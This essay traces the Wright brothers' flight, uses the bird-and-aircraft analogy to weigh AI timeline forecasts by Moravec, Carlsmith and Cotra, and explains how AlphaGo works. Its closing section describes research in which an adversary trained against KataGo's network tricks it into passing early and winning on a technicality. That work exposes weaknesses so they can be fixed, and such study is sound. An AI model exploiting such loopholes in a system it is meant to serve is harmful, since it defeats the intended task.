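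The Wright brothers made four flights on 17 December 1903. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres) over the ground against a wind of 20 miles an hour. The ground speed of the fourth flight was only about 10 miles an hour, but its airspeed was about 30. Ferber's version, in which the machine flew 266 metres four times in a row from a little slope, is less reliable than the Wrights' account. The machine started from a track but had no catapult, which the brothers added only to later versions.

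The Wrights' engine was not especially good. Tom Crouch, a historian of flight, explains in Invention & Technology that Langley's engine weighed about the same and produced four times as much power, yet Langley's aeroplane never flew. The Wrights had spent years learning how to fly with little power. In the 1901 lecture, Wilbur said balance and steering were the one serious problem left. That was a little optimistic, since he also needed better data on wings and a theory of propellers, but he was right about why his predecessors had failed.

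The 1903 machine flew very badly compared with a bird, and clearly surpassed every living bird only in weight. The brothers called the first flight "very modest compared with that of birds", and a gust wrecked the machine on the ground the same day. Two years later they were still learning to turn safely, and one of their machines rolled over while circling and hit a tree.

Observers were slow to see the importance of winged flight. About a dozen reporters came to see the Wright brothers' new machine in Dayton in 1904, but engine trouble kept it on the ground. When the brothers later flew for several minutes at a time, the reporters weren't very interested, because airships had already stayed up for longer. They missed the difference between floating in a bag of gas and staying up on wings. Chanute's survey of the field in Popular Science Monthly (1904) covered balloons as well as winged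 aircraft, when few readers could have known which would matter more.

### Copying, inspiration and shared physics

Copying a bird means reproducing the way it works. Builders of flapping-wing machines tried to do this, and none of their machines carried a person on a sustained flight before the Wrights flew. An inventor inspired by a bird takes an idea from it but carries it out by other means. If buzzards did give Wilbur the idea of twisting the wing, that was inspiration, because he used wires and a wooden frame where a buzzard uses muscles and feathers.

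Some resemblances between birds and aircraft follow from the physics of air and from geometry, and would exist even if the aircraft's designer had never seen a bird. Both stay up by pushing air downwards, and as either gets larger, its weight grows faster than its wing area. The curved wing is harder to classify. The idea reached the Wrights partly from birds, because Lilienthal had studied the wings of storks, but the Wrights chose their own curve based on which shapes did well in the wind tunnel.

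Later engineers copied even less from birds. By about the time of the First World War, most aircraft had ailerons instead of twisting wings. Ailerons are hinged flaps near the wingtips, and birds have nothing like them. Engineers still used the principle that an aircraft rolls when one wing produces more lift than the other.

The Wrights and Le Conte drew opposite conclusions from birds. For the Wrights, birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Le Conte thought they also showed how heavy it could be. The Wrights' inference is sound because one example is enough to prove that a thing is possible. Le Conte's inference also requires a reason to think that nothing heavier than the heaviest flying birds could fly, and his only reason was his high opinion of natural selection.

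### Aircraft and birds today

More than a century later, aircraft are far ahead of birds on some measures and well behind on others. The figures here are approximate.

| Measure | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | 110 km/h (common swift) | 900 km/h (airliner); over 3,500 km/h (SR-71 spy plane) |
| Greatest weight | 20 kg (living species) | 400 tonnes (loaded Boeing 747) |
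| Longest non-stop flight | 13,560 km (a bar-tailed godwit in 2022) | Over 40,000 km (round the world without refuelling) |
| Longest time in the air | Ten months (common swift) | Two months (uncrewed solar aircraft) |
| Landing | On a branch, a ledge or water | Usually on a runway; helicopters and a few jets land vertically |
| Manoeuvre | Wings fold and change shape in flight | Mostly stiff wings with hinged surfaces |
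| Repair | Wounds heal and new feathers replace worn ones | Mechanics replace the parts |

The gap in load is less impressive relative to weight. A 747 freighter carries over 100 tonnes, roughly a quarter of its total weight at take-off. Some eagles can lift prey weighing half as much as they do, though not for long. A swift can stay in the air for ten months because it catches insects as it flies, so a fair comparison of endurance might allow the aircraft to refuel in flight.

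Energy is the most complicated comparison. Orville Wright made an early one in a letter that the Shapell Manuscript Foundation has put online. He had watched buzzards circle up to about 1,000 feet and then glide away in straight lines, and he concluded that their gliding angle was no better than an aeroplane's. (He also thought that the birds had made the warm air rise by acting together, whereas in fact warm air rises by itself and the birds only have to find it.)

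The gliding angle is a good measure because it shows how much work it takes to move a given weight through the air. A glider that travels 20 metres for each metre it drops loses 50 metres of height per kilometre, which is about 490 joules of energy for each kilogram. In level flight, an engine or muscles must supply the same amount. A buzzard and an aeroplane with the same gliding angle therefore need the same energy per kilogram to fly a given distance, before counting what the engine or the muscles waste.

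A rough calculation includes that waste. A 747 burns about 12 litres of fuel per kilometre, which contains about 420 million joules. If it weighs 320 tonnes on average during the flight, it uses about 1,300 joules to carry each kilogram one kilometre. A godwit that weighed 350 grams on average and burned 200 grams of fat over 11,000 km would use about 2,000 joules. These figures are too rough to show which is more efficient, but they are surprisingly close for an airliner and a bird.

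An airliner carrying 400 passengers uses nearly 600,000 times as much energy per kilometre as a godwit, without adjusting for weight. An albatross probably uses less of its own energy per kilogram than either, because it takes most of its energy from the wind over the sea and hardly needs to flap. Sailplanes also get energy from moving air, and pilots have flown them for thousands of kilometres without using an engine.

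Le Conte had compared birds with machines *of the same weight*, and on that comparison he is still partly right. In 2003 a model aircraft weighing about 5 kg flew about 3,000 km across the Atlantic. A godwit weighs about a tenth as much and can fly more than four times as far. Small battery-powered drones usually have to land within an hour.

Scaling also favours birds in tight turns. When an aircraft doubles in size and flies correspondingly faster, its controls can start a roll only about half as quickly. A swallow is therefore agile partly because it is small, and an airliner would be sluggish even with a swallow's wings. Birds can also fold their wings to pass through a gap, or spread and tilt them to stop on a branch, which size alone does not explain. Engineers have built small experimental drones that perch, but no aircraft in ordinary use can land on a twig in a gusty wind, fly off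 again and replace its own worn parts as a bird replaces its feathers.

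## What the aircraft analogy shows about AI

Aircraft became useful while birds were still better at most of what birds do, and many people expect AI to develop in the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) turned this expectation into an argument about evidence. It responded to people who thought that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the whole economy) must be far off because the human brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient.

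### Why a complicated brain proves little

Kokotajlo imagines an optimist and a sceptic arguing about AI. The optimist thinks that size and training time matter most. She expects human-level AI within a few years of engineers being able to train a neural network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. The sceptic replies that brains learn by different rules from artificial networks, recover from damage and need far less data. Kokotajlo then imagines the same argument about flying machines in the late 1800s. The optimist thinks that the power and weight of engines matter most. The sceptic replies that birds flap, grow new feathers and soar for long distances in a way nobody understands. People were about to fly even though the sceptic was right about birds.

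Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced our complicated brain even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, would be as capable as a person. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would leave far more time for predators or accidents to kill the child. Natural selection would therefore favour compact circuits and inborn instincts, and because it tests millions of variants anyway, finding intricate improvements takes almost no extra resources. Some of the complexity may not contribute to ability, since Kokotajlo suggests that many instincts exist to keep a clever animal interested in reproducing.

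So we should expect the brain to be complicated whether AI is easy or hard. This removes a common reason for thinking that a simple AI design wouldn't work, though it doesn't show that one would.

Kokotajlo also explains how to repair the argument he is attacking. The sceptic should name a property of the brain, show that transformative AI needs it, and show that engineers won't find it soon after they have large enough models and enough training time. For example, a sceptic could choose the ability to learn from little data and argue that an AI that manages a company or designs new chips can't practise millions of times, and that if it learns slowly, its skills will be out of date before it has mastered them. The sceptic could add that researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and that larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo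 thinks this argument has a good form, but he made up its factual claims to be plausible and doubts some of them. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as persuasively that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Aircraft turned out not to need the efficiency, and the Wrights solved the problem of control.

People who say AI must first match a worm or a fly can name what they think is missing, a working copy of a small nervous system, but they rarely try to show that AI needs one. Sutton's objection that LLMs don't keep learning from experience is much stronger, because it is easy to see why a machine with general intelligence would need to.

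### The missing fly in numbers

Some invented numbers show how little the missing fly might matter. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be near or far, and consider the fact that nobody has a working copy of a fly. If advanced AI is far off, this fact is very likely, say 0.95. If it is near, the fact is still very likely, because engineers may be about to succeed by a route that has nothing to do with flies. Call that 0.90, slightly lower because better AI would help biologists too, as software already helps them trace neurons. The probability that advanced AI is near is then

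(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.925 ≈ 0.49.

It has fallen from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent.

A critic would probably accept the 0.95 and dispute the 0.90. Someone who thinks scientists will have to learn the principles of intelligence from small brains would say that if advanced AI were near, somebody would probably have copied a fly by now. Replacing 0.90 with 0.50 lowers the answer to 34 per cent, and replacing it with 0.10 lowers it to about 10 per cent. The critic therefore needs a reason to choose a low number, and Kokotajlo's repair describes the kind of reason needed.

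Adding more animals to the list would barely strengthen the critic's case, because they aren't separate evidence. A laboratory that can't copy a fly almost certainly can't copy a mouse, so the mouse adds almost no evidence. If ten uncopied animals did each count separately at the original rate, the probability would fall to about 37 per cent.

### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo also thinks flight offers some support for the optimist. Before looking at any data, he guessed that the important quantity was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that people had flown soon after engines matched bird muscle. He checked the Wrights' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant then collected figures for many engines, which showed that the ratio rose over the decades and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flights.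 Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

The data are rough. The assistant could not find figures for many engines, and for steam he often had only the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engine look worse than it was. The figure for birds comes from one species, though Kokotajlo reasonably replies that doubling or halving it would hardly change the comparison.

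His conclusion about the decade may be a little too strong. Maxim and Langley both had engines that were powerful enough and failed for other reasons, so better control might have brought powered flight forward by several years.

In May 1853, half a century before the Wrights flew, Scientific American's *Flying* printed a letter from a subscriber who proposed birds as a standard for power. Tired of "baseless projects of aerial navigation", he wanted naturalists to measure the ratio of a bird's flying strength to its weight, so that engineers could test a proposed machine on paper. A machine with a lower ratio, he wrote, "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air". The editor liked the idea but added that inventors should also compare a bird's food with a machine's fuel.

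The subscriber was comparing whole machines with whole birds, whereas Kokotajlo compares engines with muscles. The ratio turned out not to be a strict minimum. Kokotajlo estimates that the muscles of fit people deliver about a tenth as much power for their weight as bird muscle does, but in 1979 a cyclist pedalled a very light aircraft with enormous wings across the English Channel. An aircraft with good enough wings can fly with much less power for its weight than a bird.

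Birds were still a useful benchmark. Someone in 1890 who ignored feathers and flapping and tracked only engine power would have had a fairly good idea of when flight was coming. Measuring a single quantity in an animal can therefore help with forecasting even when copying the animal does not help.

Kokotajlo argues that extra power also makes the design problem easier, because engineers can get away with crude and wasteful designs. He accepts that power can't rescue every design, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. As an example of a crude machine that would work, he proposed a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, but he later admitted that a low centre of gravity doesn't do that. The mistake is instructive because balance was the problem that more power had failed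 to solve for Maxim and Langley.

### Moravec's ladder of animals

For AI, the obvious counterpart of engine power is computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends the brain signals about edges and movement from roughly a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the calculation is

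1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The estimate for the retina is 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The same conversion gives about 100 MIPS for a housefly with 100,000 neurons.

A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used these estimates to predict a series of robots, with lizard-like ones by 2010 and human-like ones by 2040.

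| Animal | MIPS | What a robot with this much computing power would do |
|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | Find its way around unfamiliar buildings |
| Lizard | 5,000 | Do simple chores, following a program for each |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Improve at its jobs through reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing tasks in a simulation |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

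Moravec used the ladder to explain why AI had disappointed people. He wrote that most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on computers of about 1 MIPS, barely enough for an insect, so he was not surprised that robots behaved like insects. A later robot with 10 MIPS steered by a few chosen landmarks, but it was still easily confused when someone moved a marker or blocked a corridor, much as an ant is when it loses its scent trail.

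None of this requires copying a fly or a mouse. Moravec allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron and conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The worm's entire nervous system is smaller than one such group.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power depended heavily on his method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1970s he counted switching events and got 1 trillion operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead and got 100 trillion, the figure in the table. Computers were getting cheaper so quickly that this hundredfold increase changed his forecast less than one might expect.

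Moravec also found support in chess, but it is weak. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec assigned to a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the match was consistent with a wide range of estimates of the brain's computing power.

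### From brains to dates, by way of the honeybee

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, looked at the question again for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He counted floating-point operations, which are simple sums on numbers in a form like scientific notation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method follows the signals between neurons:

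1. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. Each receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Similar calculations for what determines whether each neuron fires gave the same range, and Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within it. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second were more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is within the range, but Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more fully might need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second for the retina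 alone, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

Carlsmith compares his method to looking at an old brick bridge before building a new one. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use fewer. The subscriber of 1853, by contrast, thought a machine could not fly with less than a bird's ratio. Carlsmith also warns that a computer able to run a human-level program might be far too small to train one.

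His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to deal with training in her own 2020 report. Starting from the size of the brain, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when someone would be able to afford it. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

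Cotra assumed that a model and a brain with similar computing power would have roughly similar abilities, and cited bees as evidence. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this using a 2004 experiment in which bees flew into a maze and saw a picture, such as a landscape. Further in, they faced four pictures, with sugar water behind the one that matched. The bees had been trained only to find an identical picture. When the match was instead a different picture of the same kind of thing, they still chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

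Shor compared the bees with an image-recognition network that picked the right one of five categories 72.8 per cent of the time after seeing one example of each. She estimated that the bees would score about 55 per cent with five choices. The network used about 20 million operations per picture. She estimated that a bee used 4 billion operations per second for about five seconds, or 20 billion in total. By these estimates, the bee used about 1,000 times as much computation as the network and scored lower.

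The comparison was rather unfair to the bee. Its brain also has to guide it home and find flowers, whereas the network had trained for this kind of task and could do nothing else. The pictures were so far away that the bee probably saw them at about 20 by 20 pixels. Shor guessed the five-second figure. She also thought bees needed far fewer examples than the network to learn a new kind of task, which may matter more for general intelligence.

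Applying the factor of 1,000 to Cotra's model moved its middle date from around 2050 to around 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to about 2045. She took the result as modest support for using brains as a guide, because a thousandfold gap was not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. However, such wide uncertainty also made the test easy to pass.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) replied with a series of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec in 1988. He thought people could learn very little from forecasts of this kind, because brains and machines use computation too differently. Separately, he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

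Energy illustrates his objection. Computers have been able to use 20 watts, about as much as a brain, for many decades, but nobody would have forecast AGI for the year they first did. Watts are a poor benchmark because brains and computers get such different amounts of thinking from each watt. Computation could have the same problem. Shor found that a bee and a neural network differed by a factor of about 1,000 on one visual task, but she also noted that a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer. A ratio that varies so much between tasks is hard to apply to something as broad as general intelligence.

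The comparison with engines is weakest here because no known law connects operations per second with intelligence. In flight, a kilowatt does the same work in a bird as in an aeroplane, and the physics of lift determines how much weight it can hold up. Larger networks with more training usually perform better, but this pattern comes from artificial networks, so developers can't use it to work out where the human brain would fall on the same curve.

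### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and the fastest consumer graphics cards now perform roughly that many operations per second, although they cost a few thousand dollars rather than the one thousand he had hoped for.

He predicted that a lizard-like robot able to do almost any simple chore would arrive in 2010, but it did not. He also put abstract reasoning at the top of his ladder, yet LLMs reached gold-medal standard in mathematics while robots still performed poorly on the lower rungs. More computing power did bring new abilities, but not in the order in which animals evolved them.

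Moravec said he would be proved wrong if particular animal or human skills eluded robots even after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Brains, he wrote, must then have some ability that computers lack. By his figures, one good graphics card now has the computing power of a thousand mouse brains, but nobody has built a robot with a mouse's skills. However, the higher retina estimates that Carlsmith describes would raise the computing power needed to match a mouse by a factor of between 100 and a million, and a single card might then not be enough. Training such a robot could also take far more data than anyone has collected. The lack of such a robot is probably now some evidence against Moravec's view, but it is not yet decisive.

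*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, judges that the premises of Cotra's forecast were impressively correct but its conclusion was about twenty years too late. According to a passage from the essay that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over six years, the first rate gives a fivefold improvement and the second more than a 700-fold one.

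Cotra's rate came mainly from a study of how little computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Later research found that the rate varies by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. This gives Yudkowsky some support, since the forecast went wrong over how efficiently machines use computation, but Cotra's other inputs held up well for a forecast of this kind. The verdict of "twenty years too late" is also provisional, because it compares her date with what people expect now, and there is still no agreed date of arrival.

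### What flight had that intelligence may lack

General intelligence has no test as simple as the one for flight, where anyone watching the Wrights could see whether their machine stayed up and went where the pilot wanted. A satirical essay from 2022, written partly with GPT-3, imagines people judging aircraft the way they judge AI. Its narrator complains that aircraft are narrow and far from the "general flight" of birds, since no plane has ever caught a goat, thrown it off a cliff and eaten it, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest as a cuckoo chick does. The narrator concludes that "bird jobs" such as hunting and carrying messages are safe for decades, and that birds can always retrain to supervise the planes.

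The joke works because nobody wanted aircraft to do these things. It is a good reply to people who collect animal feats and treat each one as a gap in AI. But it is less effective against someone who is asking about general intelligence, because there the range of abilities is the point. Aircraft changed the world without that range, as Karpathy thinks his "ghosts" might. (Pigeons did lose the job of carrying messages, though more to the telegraph and radio than to aircraft.)

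The Wrights could also rely on known physics. Nobody had a complete theory of wings in 1903, but the brothers could use a wind tunnel to find out within hours whether one shape lifted more than another. This matters for another version of the analogy, which holds that modern AI is closer to a bird than to a blimp. On this view, hand-written chess programs were the blimps, which flew early by a method birds don't use. Neural networks are the aeroplanes, because they share the feature that matters most in a brain, a web of connections that changes with experience. The biological details they leave out are like feathers, which aeroplanes don't need.

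The details of the brain that AI leaves out may be as unnecessary to intelligence as feathers are to aircraft. Networks trained with brain-like learning rules have generally done worse than those trained with the usual method. But engineers can explain why an aircraft needs wings and not feathers because they know how lift works. There is no similar theory of intelligence, so the claim that AI doesn't need the missing details is a guess based on what has worked so far.

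Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, whereas only one living species has anything like human intelligence. People also remember the example of flight because it ended well. One of Kokotajlo's readers offered nuclear fusion as a contrasting case. The sun shows that fusion works, and physicists have known for decades how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, yet no fusion power station sells electricity. Kokotajlo calls birds and planes weak evidence, and would like somebody to study many cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature.

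Brooks drew a gloomier lesson from aviation in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, more than thirty years after his story of time travellers who copied the seats of a Boeing 747. He compares AI research before deep learning to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the breakthrough in engines that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to transform war, trade and daily life as aircraft did. But in his analogy, achieving human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which no improvement to an aeroplane will make possible. Somebody will have to invent the equivalent of a rocket, and nobody can say how long that will take because nobody knows how strong the gravity is.

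Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy also holds only if human-level intelligence requires a different principle from the one developers already use, which is the point in dispute. One of his readers objected that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, but a great deal between current AI and the human level. If Brooks is right, progress toward human-level AI should stop at some point, however much computing power and data developers add.

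## Go: winning by search and self-play

For decades, it seemed that progress in AI might stop at Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices per move, compared with about 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. That gives about 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess.

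No computer can check more than a tiny fraction of the possible games of chess or Go. But a chess program can look some moves ahead and then score the position using rules that people wrote, such as how much each piece is worth. Nobody could write good rules like these for Go, where all stones are alike and the value of each depends on the others around it. Strong players relied on a feel for the position that they could not fully explain, so many people thought the game needed human intuition. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), programs with hand-written rules reached a mid-level amateur standard, and later ones that sampled many possible continuations reached a strong amateur level.

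### Two networks and a search

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built a much stronger program called AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its three main parts.

The first is a policy network, which takes in the board position and gives every legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it could predict the human's next move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier programs. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

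The second part is a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. So they had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

The third part is a tree search, which explores possible continuations. AlphaGo runs many simulations before each move, and each simulation has four steps:

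1. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves for both players until it reaches the edge of what it has already explored.
2. It evaluates that position with the value network. It also plays the game out to the end with a faster, cruder move-picker, and averages the two results.
3. It adds the average to the record of every move on the path.
4. It uses the updated records to choose the path for the next simulation.

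When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most often.

To pick a path, the program gives each move a score of *Q* + *u* and follows the highest. *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The bonus *u* is

*u* = 5 × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

where *P* is the move's prior probability, which comes from the policy network. The constant 5 is the one AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, its first professional opponent. Suppose there are only three candidate moves and the program has run 100 simulations, so that 5 × √100 = 50. The other numbers are invented:

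| Move | Prior probability | Visits | Average result (*Q*) | Bonus (*u*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 79 | +0.10 | 50 × 0.80 / 80 = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.16 | 19 | +0.30 | 50 × 0.16 / 20 = 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.04 | 2 | −0.20 | 50 × 0.04 / 3 = 0.67 | 0.47 |

The next simulation tries B. Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at +0.2 and the quick play-out ends in a win, which counts as +1. These two scores average +0.6, so B's average result rises from 0.30 to (19 × 0.30 + 0.6) / 20 = 0.315. Its bonus falls slightly because it now has 20 visits.

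If the program had to move now, it would play A, the move the policy network had learned to expect from a human. But if A's average result stayed at about +0.10 and B's at about +0.30, B would overtake A after about 1,000 simulations. The policy network therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and the results gradually outweigh it. C has a poor average, but its large bonus leads the program to try it again occasionally, in case the first two results were misleading.

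Search made the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning 79 per cent of games, the policy network scored 1,517 by itself and the complete single-machine program scored 2,890. The complete program should therefore win more than 99.9 per cent of its games against the network alone. The network did something similar to what people call intuition, but without search it was much weaker than a professional.

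### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start, and experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games played the same week, but both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

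Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that the last game was close until the end.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said the figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. Fan thought no experienced player would have chosen the move. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

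The low probability is less remarkable than it sounds. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human would still play one of them about once every 50 moves, usually by mistake. Move 37 was unusual because it was very good. AlphaGo's search gives almost no bonus to a move with such a low prior probability, so AlphaGo could have chosen it only because the simulations that tried it went well. People can find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, which also had a probability of 1 in 10,000 in AlphaGo's data.

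### Learning without human games

There is some truth in the objection that AlphaGo was only recycling human play, since its policy network had learned from human games. Silver's team found that the search worked better with this original network than with the improved copy, although the copy was the stronger player. They thought this was probably because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves.

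The objection does not apply to the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that had the rules of the game but no human games to learn from. One network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the program no longer played positions out to the end during its search.

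The training relies on the fact that a search usually finds better moves than the network suggests. At first the network's weights are random, so it plays at random. It plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

In the first term, *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The second term is smallest when the network's probability for each move, *p*, matches the search's probability, *π*, which depends on how often the simulations visited the move. The third term keeps the weights, *θ*, from growing too large. In the example above, the search would divide its visits about equally between A and B after 1,000 simulations. Training would then move the network's probabilities for A and B from 80 and 16 per cent towards 50 per cent each. The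 next search starts from these improved probabilities and finds even better moves.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played the version that had beaten Lee and won 100–0. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the older program used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had a similar design but had also learned from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

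AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of forced moves that human beginners learn about almost immediately. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Human games were therefore unnecessary, and copying them too closely may have been a handicap.

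Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary by the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that AIs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. This is clearly true in Go, where the rules let a program score its own games perfectly, but most tasks have no such rules. Programs that write code, for example, have depended heavily on human text. DeepMind extended self-play to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), but both games also have exact rules and a clear winner.

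### What AlphaGo owes to animals

The design of AlphaGo's many-layered networks goes back to biological research on vision. Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a patch of the board five points wide, and later layers combine these signals into larger patterns. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found some cells that responded to an edge in one small part of the view and others that seemed to combine such signals. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with a similar structure in 1980, and LeCun and others later trained such networks to read handwriting.

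Reinforcement learning has roots in animal psychology. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a latch, and found that they escaped faster with practice. He concluded that actions with satisfying results become more likely. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto later developed some of the main methods of reinforcement learning, partly from models of how animals learn to expect rewards. In the 1990s neuroscientists found dopamine neurons in monkeys that signal the difference between an expected reward and the actual one, which some of these methods also calculate.

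These uses of biology are closer to the Wrights' use of buzzards than to copying. Nobody had to build an artificial cat first, or even understand how a whole cat works.

In other ways the method is very unlike anything an animal does:

- **Practice.** A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in three days.
- **Simulation.** The program can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. No animal can predict its surroundings like that, and human players who read ahead in their heads lose track or overlook replies.
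- **Body.** AlphaGo received the position as data, and a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones on the board in Seoul.

Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it chose them more carefully and judged them better. They suggest this is perhaps closer to how humans play. The comparison is broadly reasonable, since both people and AlphaGo combine quick judgement with looking ahead, but they learn that judgement in very different ways.

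AlphaGo refutes the strict claim that AI must match a worm or a fly before it can surpass humans at even a narrow task. When it beat Lee, the best-known worm simulation could do little more than crawl, and nobody had a complete map of an adult fly's brain. AlphaGo is also a better counterexample than Pinker's program for recalling digits, because people had always expected machines to be good at storing digits, whereas many had thought Go needed intuition.

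AlphaGo's success is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Most of what people do has no exact rules to simulate, no agreed winner and no way to practise millions of times. Its success is therefore compatible with the view that AI must learn from animals how to manage without these advantages.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Later research found that programs of this kind can be far better than people on average and still lose to very poor play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which was trained similarly to AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

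The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. These wins were close to a technicality, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

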